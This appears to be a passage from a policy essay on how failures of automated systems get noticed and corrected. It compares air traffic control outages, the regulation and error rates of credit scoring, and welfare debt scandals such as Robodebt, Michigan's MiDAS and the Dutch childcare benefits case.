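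The Guam case suggests that a permanent, expert supervisor is not enough. The FAA had the engineers and the records, but the FAA itself had decided to disable the alarm. Part of the trouble may have been that it both runs US air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. The case also shows that faults in air traffic software are not always noticed quickly. A trading program that sends wrong orders loses money within minutes, but a disabled alarm causes no visible harm until an aircraft needs it.

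### The UK flight plan failure

The UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023 began with one valid flight plan, for a journey from Los Angeles to Paris. NERL's software had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It chose Deauville in France, coded DVL, as the exit point, then checked for DVL in the airline's original plan. The code was there, but it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

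The software treated this as a sign of corrupt data and shut itself down so that nothing false would reach controllers. The backup took over, ran the same code on the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour compared with about 800 in a normal busy period, and NERL restricted flights for safety. The CAA later estimated that the failure had affected over 700,000 passengers and others. The independent panel it appointed to investigate put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

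Assurance nearly prevented this failure. NERL had foreseen the problem of duplicate codes and included it in the design document, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the relevant logic when writing the code, and neither company's testing caught the omission. Both argued that nobody could reasonably have predicted the exact circumstances, and NERL pointed out that the software had processed over 15 million flight plans without encountering them. That is a fair point about the particular flight, but a weaker defence of the testing, since the missing feature was already a listed requirement.

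According to the panel, the CAA team overseeing NERL's systems went from three engineering inspectors to two when the company introduced the software in 2018, with some help from inspectors of airport systems. The CAA audited none of the later upgrades to this software, largely because they involved no major changes in function and a failure seemed unlikely to endanger anyone. The panel acknowledged that the CAA was right about safety, since nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the breakdown.

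But the CAA had chosen its audits mainly on safety grounds. It did not ordinarily consider how much a failure would reduce the number of flights, even though this was the harm passengers were most likely to suffer. The panel recommended that it give this more weight and review whether it had enough staff. The CAA had the same powers and access for both kinds of harm, but paid close attention to safety and little to lost flights, so what a standing supervisor is required to look for seems to matter more than whether one exists.

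Airlines had far more opportunity to influence the review than passengers did. The panel met airlines and airports, which complained at length about late notice and poor communication. To survey affected passengers, the panel needed the airlines' contact lists, but the airlines declined to help, and one suggested that consumer research was a distraction. The panel relied on interviews instead, which gave no reliable estimate of the total effect on passengers. Organised victims such as airlines and airports are useful to a supervisor, but they do not necessarily represent everyone who was harmed.

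### Did money follow warnings or failures?

US air traffic control offers a rough test of what prompts politicians to act, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported on problems with the FAA's modernisation for more than four decades. The first full plan, in 1982, put the cost at about $10 billion, and by 1995 the estimate was $36 billion. The next programme, NextGen, received about $1 billion a year from 2012 to 2023. If the auditors' warnings had affected funding, that budget should not have stayed so flat.

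GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) made the case again in more detail. Of the FAA's 138 air traffic systems, 51 were unsustainable, meaning the agency lacked the money, parts or skills to maintain them. Another 54 were potentially unsustainable. GAO identified 17 as both unsustainable and critical. The FAA did not expect to finish replacing or modernising any of these 17 for at least six years, and it had no current project for four of them.

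Even this expert warning depended on a visible failure. The FAA began the review that produced the ratings after the system that sends safety notices to pilots broke down in January 2023. The agency stopped departures for about two hours, which led to more than 1,300 cancellations.

Congress voted $12.5 billion in July 2025, roughly what NextGen would have received in twelve years. The vote came ten months after the GAO report, but it also followed a collision near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, and radar and radio outages at Newark that spring. The timing alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the vote. The collision had raised questions about helicopter routes more than about ageing equipment, so it was an odd reason to buy new radars and telephone lines. Party politics also has to be considered, because the money was part of a large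 budget law that the governing party could pass with only its own votes.

The November 2026 fault is a cleaner test, because the expert case did not change overnight. On 12 November the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, and the White House budget chief formally asked Congress for $30.1 billion. The next afternoon the network that carries radar and radio signals between FAA sites became unstable, and the agency stopped departures across the country. *Trump administration ups ante on aviation funds after ground stop* (Livingston, 2026) reports that the request had risen to $50 billion by that night, and that officials had not fully explained what the extra money was for.

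The stoppage lasted from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's statement, carried by the trade publisher Halldale as *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Roughly 1,000 connection attempts hit the network every four to five seconds, disrupting radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Operators cancelled some 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage. No decision software failed, but controllers and their software both depend on that network.

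The parties still disagree about the cause, and each gives an account that suits it. The FAA first attributed the instability to its old network and said its modernisation work was not responsible. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router, and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had configured a router wrongly and that monitoring had been inadequate.

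ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that Duffy also admitted the FAA's oversight of the contractor had been inadequate, and that his department had asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. If poor configuration and monitoring were the main faults, new equipment alone would not fix them. The failure had drawn attention to the network, but the most prominent proposal was to make the budget much larger, not to supervise contractors more closely.

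*Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that members of both parties asked how the FAA had spent the first $12.5 billion. Senator Tammy Duckworth did not dispute the scale of the request, since her own estimate for the work was $48 billion, but she objected that a letter of a page and a half was not a plan. Dozens of aviation groups pressed Congress for at least $30 billion, according to *Aviation groups urge Congress to fund FAA's $30 billion request to modernize* (Richardson, 2026). By early December the failure had led to hearings in both chambers and a bigger request, but no new money.

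### What trading and air traffic control have in common

Losses in both fields are often obvious immediately, and they fall on organisations that can act on them. A trading firm can see its balance falling. An airline knows which of its aircraft are grounded and what each hour costs, and it has a trade association to complain on its behalf. Neither needs press coverage to draw attention to the problem, whereas a benefit claimant underpaid by £20 a week has none of these advantages.

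The records are also unusually good. Exchanges log orders to a fraction of a second, and aviation authorities keep radar data and recordings of radio conversations. Investigators can therefore reconstruct a failure, which would be difficult if an agency had kept only its final decisions. But in 2010 the trading records were scattered among many exchanges and brokers, which is one reason the full report took almost five months. In 2012 the SEC decided to require a single audit trail for US share and options trading. Records also help little if nobody reads them in time, as happened with Knight's emails.

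Each field has a permanent supervisor with technical staff, although Guam and the UK failure show how much these supervisors can miss. They seem to do best when they are accountable for the harm, when someone outside the operating organisation can challenge them, and when industry shares their goals. Airlines share their passengers' interest in safety, but trading firms had more to lose from inspections of their source code, and the regulator backed down.

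These conditions usually occur together, so two fields are not enough to show which matters most. In the UK case, most of the conditions stay the same while the type of harm differs, which suggests that a supervisor's mandate has an effect of its own.

### How much depended on disasters

Almost every control described here followed a conspicuous failure, but most also built on something that specialists had already started:

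| Control | Failure before it | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| US confidential reporting scheme, 1976 | Airliner crash near Washington, 1974 | One airline's internal scheme |
| Pauses for single stocks, June 2010 | Flash crash, May 2010 | Market-wide trading halts |
| Market access rule, November 2010 | Flash crash, May 2010 | SEC proposal of January 2010 |
| Regulation SCI, 2014 | Knight and exchange failures, 2012–13 | Voluntary SEC programme |
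| FAA review of all its systems, 2023 | Pilot notice outage, January 2023 | Decades of GAO warnings |
| $12.5 billion for air traffic control, 2025 | Reagan airport collision and Newark outages | GAO's 2024 report |

The first row shows why regulators came to value reports from staff so highly. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their own airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. NASA's scheme for collecting such reports began in 1976 and has continued long after most people forgot the crash.

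So the weaker version of the attention theory holds. Disasters let officials create or strengthen many of these controls, some of which might otherwise have taken years longer. But the attention a disaster drew does not explain what officials chose to do with it. The event could speed up a proposal that specialists had ready, as the SEC did in 2010, but politicians were more likely to choose a large round number when no such proposal existed.

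A disaster also does not guarantee that new checks will influence decisions. The FAA reviewed its air traffic systems after the 2023 outage and decided to repeat the review every year. But officials told GAO that they had not used the first year's results to set investment priorities, because the review had finished too late for the 2024 update of their plans.

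## How did credit scoring come under legal control while staying mostly out of sight?

Credit scoring mistakes affect people one at a time, and none has been as visible as a flash crash or a nationwide grounding of flights. Few people in the UK survey had heard of AI that assesses whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Yet US lenders have had to explain refusals to applicants since the 1970s, because Congress briefly took a strong interest in credit files.

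### What a score measures

Credit bureaus are companies that collect borrowing records. The three largest in the US are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders regularly send them each customer's balances and payments. To build a score, statisticians take old files and find out which borrowers later fell seriously behind, often within two years. They then assign points based on what in the files distinguished those borrowers from the rest. The best-known US score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850 and depends mostly on whether someone has paid on time and how much they owe.

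The lender sets the minimum score for a loan. Suppose it earns $500 when a borrower repays and loses $9,500 when one defaults. It breaks even when 19 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, so it refuses anyone whose score implies more than a 5% chance of default. One false late payment on a reliable borrower's file can raise the estimated risk above 5%, and the lender, who sees only the file, has no reason to suspect the error.

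### A few years of attention

In the 1960s, credit files contained much more than payment records. Investigators for firms such as the Retail Credit Company, which later became Equifax, asked neighbours about a person's drinking and marriage, and that person had no right to know what the neighbours said. House and Senate committees held hearings on the industry in 1968 and 1969, and in October 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), sponsored by Senator William Proxmire. It let people dispute errors in their files and required a lender that refused someone because of a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it.

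The industry still got much of what it wanted. The Act protected bureaus from most defamation suits, and at first it entitled people to hear the "nature and substance" of their file but not to have a copy. Congress gave them the right to a copy in 1996 and to a free annual report in 2003.

The second law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), followed a similar course. In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress had created, heard about lenders who ignored a wife's income or insisted on her husband's signature. Congress passed the ECOA in 1974, banning credit discrimination by sex or marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) describes how Congress rewrote the Act in 1976 to cover race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The new version also gave applicants who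 were refused credit the right to be told why.

Legislators were thinking mainly of clerks and investigators when they wrote the laws, and the general-purpose FICO score was not introduced until 1989. The laws still covered it because they regulate credit decisions and the files used to make them, whatever method a lender uses. This is good evidence for the weaker attention theory, since the controls have remained in place for decades after public attention faded.

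### From a refusal to a corrected file

A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, and usually when it will not lend on anything like the terms requested. The process then works roughly as follows:

1. The lender has 30 days from a complete application to give its decision. It must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.
2. If it used a score, it works out which items cost the applicant most. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each item with the average among people who only just passed. The lender cannot simply reply that the score was too low.
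3. If it used a credit report, the notice must also name the bureau and give the score. The applicant then has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy.
4. The applicant checks the copy and disputes anything that looks wrong. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete whatever it cannot verify.
5. The applicant can apply again, but the lender has no duty to reopen the first decision.

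The second step is easier to see with invented figures. This applicant scored 150 and the pass mark was 180:

| Item | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Balances | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 25 | None |
| Recent applications | 25 | 20 | None |

The notice would list late payments as the first reason and high balances as the second. If the late payments belong to a stranger with a similar name, removing them could add 35 points, and the applicant would pass with 185.

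The letter therefore helps people with the parts of complaining that Jason, the Dutch housing applicant, could not manage. They learn from it that a decision went against them, roughly why, and who holds the data. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions follows the same model.

The notice requirement has gaps. Someone who applies for a card without requesting a particular limit, and gets a low one, may receive no notice at all. Each notice also covers only one person, so an applicant refused for high balances can't tell whether the lender is more lenient with other people who have the same balances. Finding that out requires access to thousands of applications.

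### How often the files are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, reported the best evidence on credit report errors to Congress in December 2012. Its researchers recruited 1,001 randomly chosen consumers, reviewed nearly 3,000 credit reports with them, and encouraged them to dispute mistakes. About 26% found an error that might affect their score, and 21% got at least one report changed. The score changed for 13%. About 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans.

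Most people's files were good enough, but 5% of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be 10 million people. The participants also had expert help, so the study probably overstates how many errors people would find alone.

Disputing an error did not always settle it. In 2015 the FTC went back to 121 participants who had not received all the corrections they requested. Nearly 70% still thought their credit report was wrong, and half of those planned to drop the dispute.

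### What 5.8 million complaints can and cannot show

People who can't resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The CFPB forwards complaints to companies, requires a reply and publishes data on the outcomes. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, more than 37 times as many as in 2019. Of the complaints sent to them, companies closed 51% with only an explanation. They reported non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry, for 40%, and paid money in 0.02%. Most of the rest got an administrative response, which companies use when, for example, they suspect fraud.

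Many of these complaints were mass-produced. The CFPB blames credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, even accurate ones. It also blames social media influencers and AI tools that make filing almost effortless. One submission can also generate complaints against four companies, so far fewer than 5.8 million people were involved.

It is hard to say how much smaller. Across all financial products, companies sent back about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, but a single credit bureau made over 90% of those returns, so the total depends heavily on the judgment of a company with an interest in the answer. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House subcommittee had found the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties too broad, which led them to dismiss genuine complaints. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also identified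 near-identical replies that the bureaus had used more than 1,000 times each.

The state figures suggest that the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of errors. In 2025, Georgia had about 4,300 credit reporting complaints per 100,000 residents and Vermont had about 150, based on 2020 census populations. Credit files in Georgia are very unlikely to be 29 times as bad, so most of the difference must come from who complains and who encourages them to.

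The share of complaints that end in relief is more informative, because it has changed with the CFPB's behaviour. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022) reports that when consumers complained about errors they said they had already disputed, the three big bureaus gave relief in nearly 25% of cases in 2019 and under 2% in 2021. The CFPB publicly criticised the companies in January 2022, and relief rates rose over the next few years.

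The share of complaints resolved in consumers' favour later fell at two of the three companies. In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, took over the CFPB and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. According to ProPublica's analysis, Experian's share fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025, and by October TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before. Equifax showed no similar decline. Days before the change of president, it had signed a consent order with the CFPB, paying $15 million and accepting years of oversight of how it handles disputes.

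That looks a lot like an effect of supervision, though three companies are a small sample. In a statement on its complaint system, the CFPB objects that companies had used different definitions of relief. It adds that the three bureaus together reported relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The differing definitions weaken comparisons between companies more than a comparison of Experian with itself a year earlier. A company could still lower its own relief rate by changing how it sorts complaints, and TransUnion says it changed its process for complaints from third parties.

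Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whom ProPublica interviewed, faced none of the obstacles that usually stop people from complaining. She knew that a $240,000 student loan on her credit report belonged to her ex-husband and had lowered her score by about 85 points. The loan's account manager had confirmed in writing that she did not owe it. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then went to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. When she tried again by certified mail, TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

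Cost is probably part of the explanation. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items. If those workers had checked every item themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

### The Apple Card complaint

In November 2019 a software developer, David Heinemeier Hansson, complained on Twitter that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Others complained too, and within days the New York State Department of Financial Services was investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card. The card was then about three months old, according to Banking Dive.

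Credit limits are unusually easy to compare within a household, so the couple had noticed a difference that an ordinary notice would not have shown them, but they could see only two cases. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and by March 2021 had found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or in the effects of the bank's policies, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Spouses who share their finances can have quite different credit histories. One may be only an authorised user on a card, for instance, and a bank may give that card less weight when assessing them.

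New York's Department of Financial Services investigated this bank because of complaints on Twitter. Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) confirms that the department began after seeing the tweets. The complaints gave no reason to think that the bank was worse than its competitors, but its card was new, famous and easy to discuss. A regulator looking for discriminatory lending might have started with a sample of lenders instead.

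The investigation was still useful because 400,000 applications are far better evidence than two. It worked because the department already had power over the bank and could demand its records. Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination* reports that the investigation also led Linda Lacewell, the head of the department, to say that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed modernising.

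The Apple Card did have serious faults, but they were different ones, and few complaints about them had gone viral. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay about $89 million. Michigan Public (2024) reports that customer service had been very poor, and that many customers who expected interest-free payments for Apple devices had to pay interest.

### Two European rulings

Two people in Europe have recently helped credit applicants more by going to court than any publicity campaign has. Both relied on the GDPR and its limits on fully automated decisions in Article 22.

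The first had been refused a loan in Germany and wanted to know how SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. The lender could not explain the score, so she could not get a full explanation from either of them.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is lawful only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent, and with safeguards. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organisations, or by adding a bank employee who nearly always follows the score. But it may not cover a lender that gives real weight to other evidence,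 and applicants can't easily tell whether theirs does.

The second case, decided in February 2025, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach that result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the outcome, much as the invented table above does.

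Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court said that a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible compromise that the parties to the dispute over trading firms' source code never reached.

The European right covers more than the American one because it includes how the score was produced, not just the main reasons for a refusal. But applicants have to ask for this explanation, and most don't. A US lender must write to everyone it turns down, so more people probably learn something from the American letter, even though it is less detailed.

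### Loosening the US rules

A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 removed disparate-impact claims from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, the US law against lending discrimination. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July. Under disparate-impact liability, a lender can break the law with a neutral policy that falls much more heavily on a protected group and has no good business justification. This matters for scoring because a statistical model has no motives to prove. Regulation B had accepted such claims for almost half a century, and its official commentary applied them to credit scoring systems.

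Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and the Supreme Court accepts disparate-impact claims under a separate housing law, which helps mortgage applicants. State laws may also go further. But Hansson had told Bloomberg that the Apple Card's problem was a discriminatory outcome without discriminatory intent. Under the CFPB's new reading of ECOA, such an outcome would not violate the law even if proven.

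The legal dispute is mostly about what Congress meant. The CFPB points out that ECOA contains no language about effects, unlike the employment and housing statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects. It also worries that lenders might start considering race or sex to balance their results. Opponents reply that the committee reports of the 1970s plainly show that the committees expected regulators to look at effects, and that complex models make doing so more necessary.

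This case only partly fits quiet politics, the theory that business does best when voters aren't watching. Many industry groups supported the rule, and critics complained that the 30-day comment period ran over Thanksgiving. But the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, compared with a few dozen letters when it asked about similar issues in 2020. That is roughly one comment for every 4,000 US adults, so the change was noticed but hardly roused the general public. Most comments opposed the rule, but the CFPB adopted it as proposed. The main push came from the president, who had ordered agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability wherever they could. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) describes a companion rule on small business lending data that also carried out presidential orders.

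Changes to the complaint system fit the theory better. In February 2026 the CFPB added notices warning people not to complain about a credit report unless they had first disputed the error with the bureau. The notices appeared a week after a letter from the bureaus' trade association, ProPublica reports. The CFPB had a real reason to act, because it was receiving a flood of dubious complaints. But the new test depends on whether consumers have already disputed the error, and companies and consumers disagree about that. About 90% of complainants say they have, while Equifax confirmed this in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. In June the CFPB announced wider changes, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026) ranks among the most significant since the system opened in 2011.

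Enforcement shrank as well. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* counted four public enforcement actions on credit reporting and related services in 2025, while the CFPB dismissed six such matters, including a lawsuit against TransUnion. Press coverage brought some pressure. ProPublica reports that four Democratic senators wrote to the credit bureaus about its findings, but as members of the minority party, they could not compel answers.

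Courts have protected the CFPB more effectively than publicity has. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked an attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of the agency's staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful, as two other judges had already ruled (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). These rulings keep the agency in existence but don't make its leaders bring cases.

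The new discrimination rule is also in court. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a challenge on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Their suit was the second such challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

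The adverse action notice has survived all of this, largely because Congress wrote it into the statutes. Disparate-impact liability was easier to remove because regulators had put it in a regulation based on committee reports, and later officials could read the same Act differently.

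## Why did faulty welfare systems run for years before they were stopped?

When agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands demanded thousands of dollars or euros back from welfare claimants, the claimants had far less information than a refused US loan applicant gets. The three agencies made quite different mistakes, but in each place a lawyer or judge had described the problem in writing well before the press took much interest, so ignorance cannot explain the whole delay.

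### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia calculates unemployment and similar benefits each fortnight, based on what a person earned in that fortnight. Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme run by the Department of Human Services, used earnings figures for longer periods instead. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme explains the process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings a claimant had declared. If the two did not match, the department asked the claimant to explain the difference online. If the claimant did not reply, could not prove their case, or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the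 same amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income and so owing nothing. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The department also added a 10% penalty to many debts, which would bring this one to A$6,435.

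The department had good reason to expect such errors. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand, according to a summary of the commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Averaging would therefore usually lead the department to demand the wrong amount, although some of the differences may have been small and some of the people affected probably did owe money.

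Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 files a year by hand and occasionally used averaging, often with the claimant's agreement. They contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible. That was about 14 times as many as staff would have checked in that time. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

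Those savings depended on keeping claimants away from staff, so the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, averaging was likely to be the usual outcome, although officials later defended it as a last resort.

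The number of people harmed depends on what counts as harm. SBS reports that the Robodebt scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims. The harm was not only financial. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

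### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

The first documented warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice that averaging did not comply with the law, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal sent to ministers the following March did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

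The department put the automated version into full operation in September 2016, and complaints soon followed. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), the independent MP Andrew Wilkie recalls raising the alarm in 2016 after hearing from distressed constituents. *Introduction and background*, from a Senate inquiry (Parliament of Australia), dates wider public concern to December 2016 and early January 2017, when newspapers were reporting claims of a high error rate.

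Up to this point, fire-alarm oversight worked much as McCubbins and Schwartz would have expected. People complained, journalists and an MP took up their cases, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also began an inquiry.

But the Ombudsman's staff relied on the departments for truthful information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official intentionally misled them. The royal commission had earlier found that they received the 2014 legal advice with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with law and policy. The scheme then resumed and ran for another two and a half years.

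A month before that report, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, had ruled that using averages to raise debts was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that many other tribunal decisions rejected averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and other claimants could not easily read it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended a system for publishing such decisions when they raise important points of law.

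Ministers responded aggressively to the coverage instead of treating it as a reason to check the scheme's legal basis. The Goulburn Post reports that the royal commission accused one minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism. The government also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's practical problems, but never took delivery of the critical report PwC prepared.

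Legal action ended Robodebt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that year. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay the money it had collected.

### Michigan's missing records

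Michigan's system made a different kind of error. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began operating in October 2013 and decided who qualified for unemployment insurance and who had committed fraud. For almost two years, it could make a fraud finding with no human check. Penalties could reach four times the amount in dispute, so someone told to repay $5,000 might owe $25,000 in total. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

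MiDAS seems to have gone wrong because it often lacked the documents it needed. Detroit Free Press reporters obtained state records and appeal decisions and described them in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which Government Technology carried. Some information had not transferred properly from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Other documents arrived by fax or post, and the agency scanned them into a separate system that MiDAS could not read.

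Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported that he quit his job in August 2013. The agency accused him of fraud anyway, then admitted at his appeal hearing that he had done nothing wrong. Another claimant, Gregory Saltzman, forgot to register for work, which should have stopped his benefits. The system kept paying him for months, and the agency then accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties. The judge in his case pointed out that failing to register doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting benefits.

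Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong. That percentage applies to cases decided automatically, in which the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of about 47.5% for those it had reviewed that year. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff involvement clearly did not make the fraud findings reliable.

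Administrative judges noticed the problem first. On 29 April 2014, less than seven months after the launch, the judge in Kester's case blamed a "glitch" in the new system. Another judge wrote in July that MiDAS could not read the information claimants had supplied. Consultants working for the state also reported difficulties with the old data that year, but mostly praised the system's efficiency. The agency kept losing appeals but apparently did not ask why.

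It stopped making fraud findings without human review on 7 August 2015. The exact reason is hard to establish, partly because officials refused to discuss the fault. By that date, local television had begun to cover the false accusations, and claimants' lawyers were preparing or bringing cases. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study of cancelled government systems, credits legal challenges with eventually ending the automatic findings.

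State auditors later documented the failure in two 2016 reports, which Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises. The auditors found that the agency had won only 8% of fraud appeals, and that its 2014 notices were so inadequate that people could not appeal in time. So the judges who spotted the fault probably saw only a small part of it. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

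### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software helped to choose whom to investigate, but a rule that officials applied caused most of the financial damage. The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. A parent with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive €10,000 and have to contribute €2,000. If she paid only €1,800, a proportionate correction might cost her a few hundred euros. Under the "all or nothing" approach, she had to repay the full €10,000, although she had already spent it on childcare.

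The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes how the tax authority treated a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution in much the same way. If it suspected malice or gross negligence, it also refused an income-based repayment plan. The parent in the example would then have to pay about €417 a month for two years, and might lose her car or home if she fell behind. The authority labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as suspected of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019. A later random check found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by 2020 standards, for instance because nobody had recorded a proper reason.

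Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the software as a model that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Staff then made extra checks on the applications it selected. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of this indicator discriminatory.

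Parents could also come under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. A special anti-fraud team investigated agencies, and the tax authority sometimes stopped payments to all of an agency's clients before looking at any individual case. Officials assumed that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this.

*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. Many had low incomes, because people with low incomes received the largest allowances and so faced the largest debts. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (NL Times, 2024) reports that the authorities removed hundreds of children from their homes as a result of the affair.

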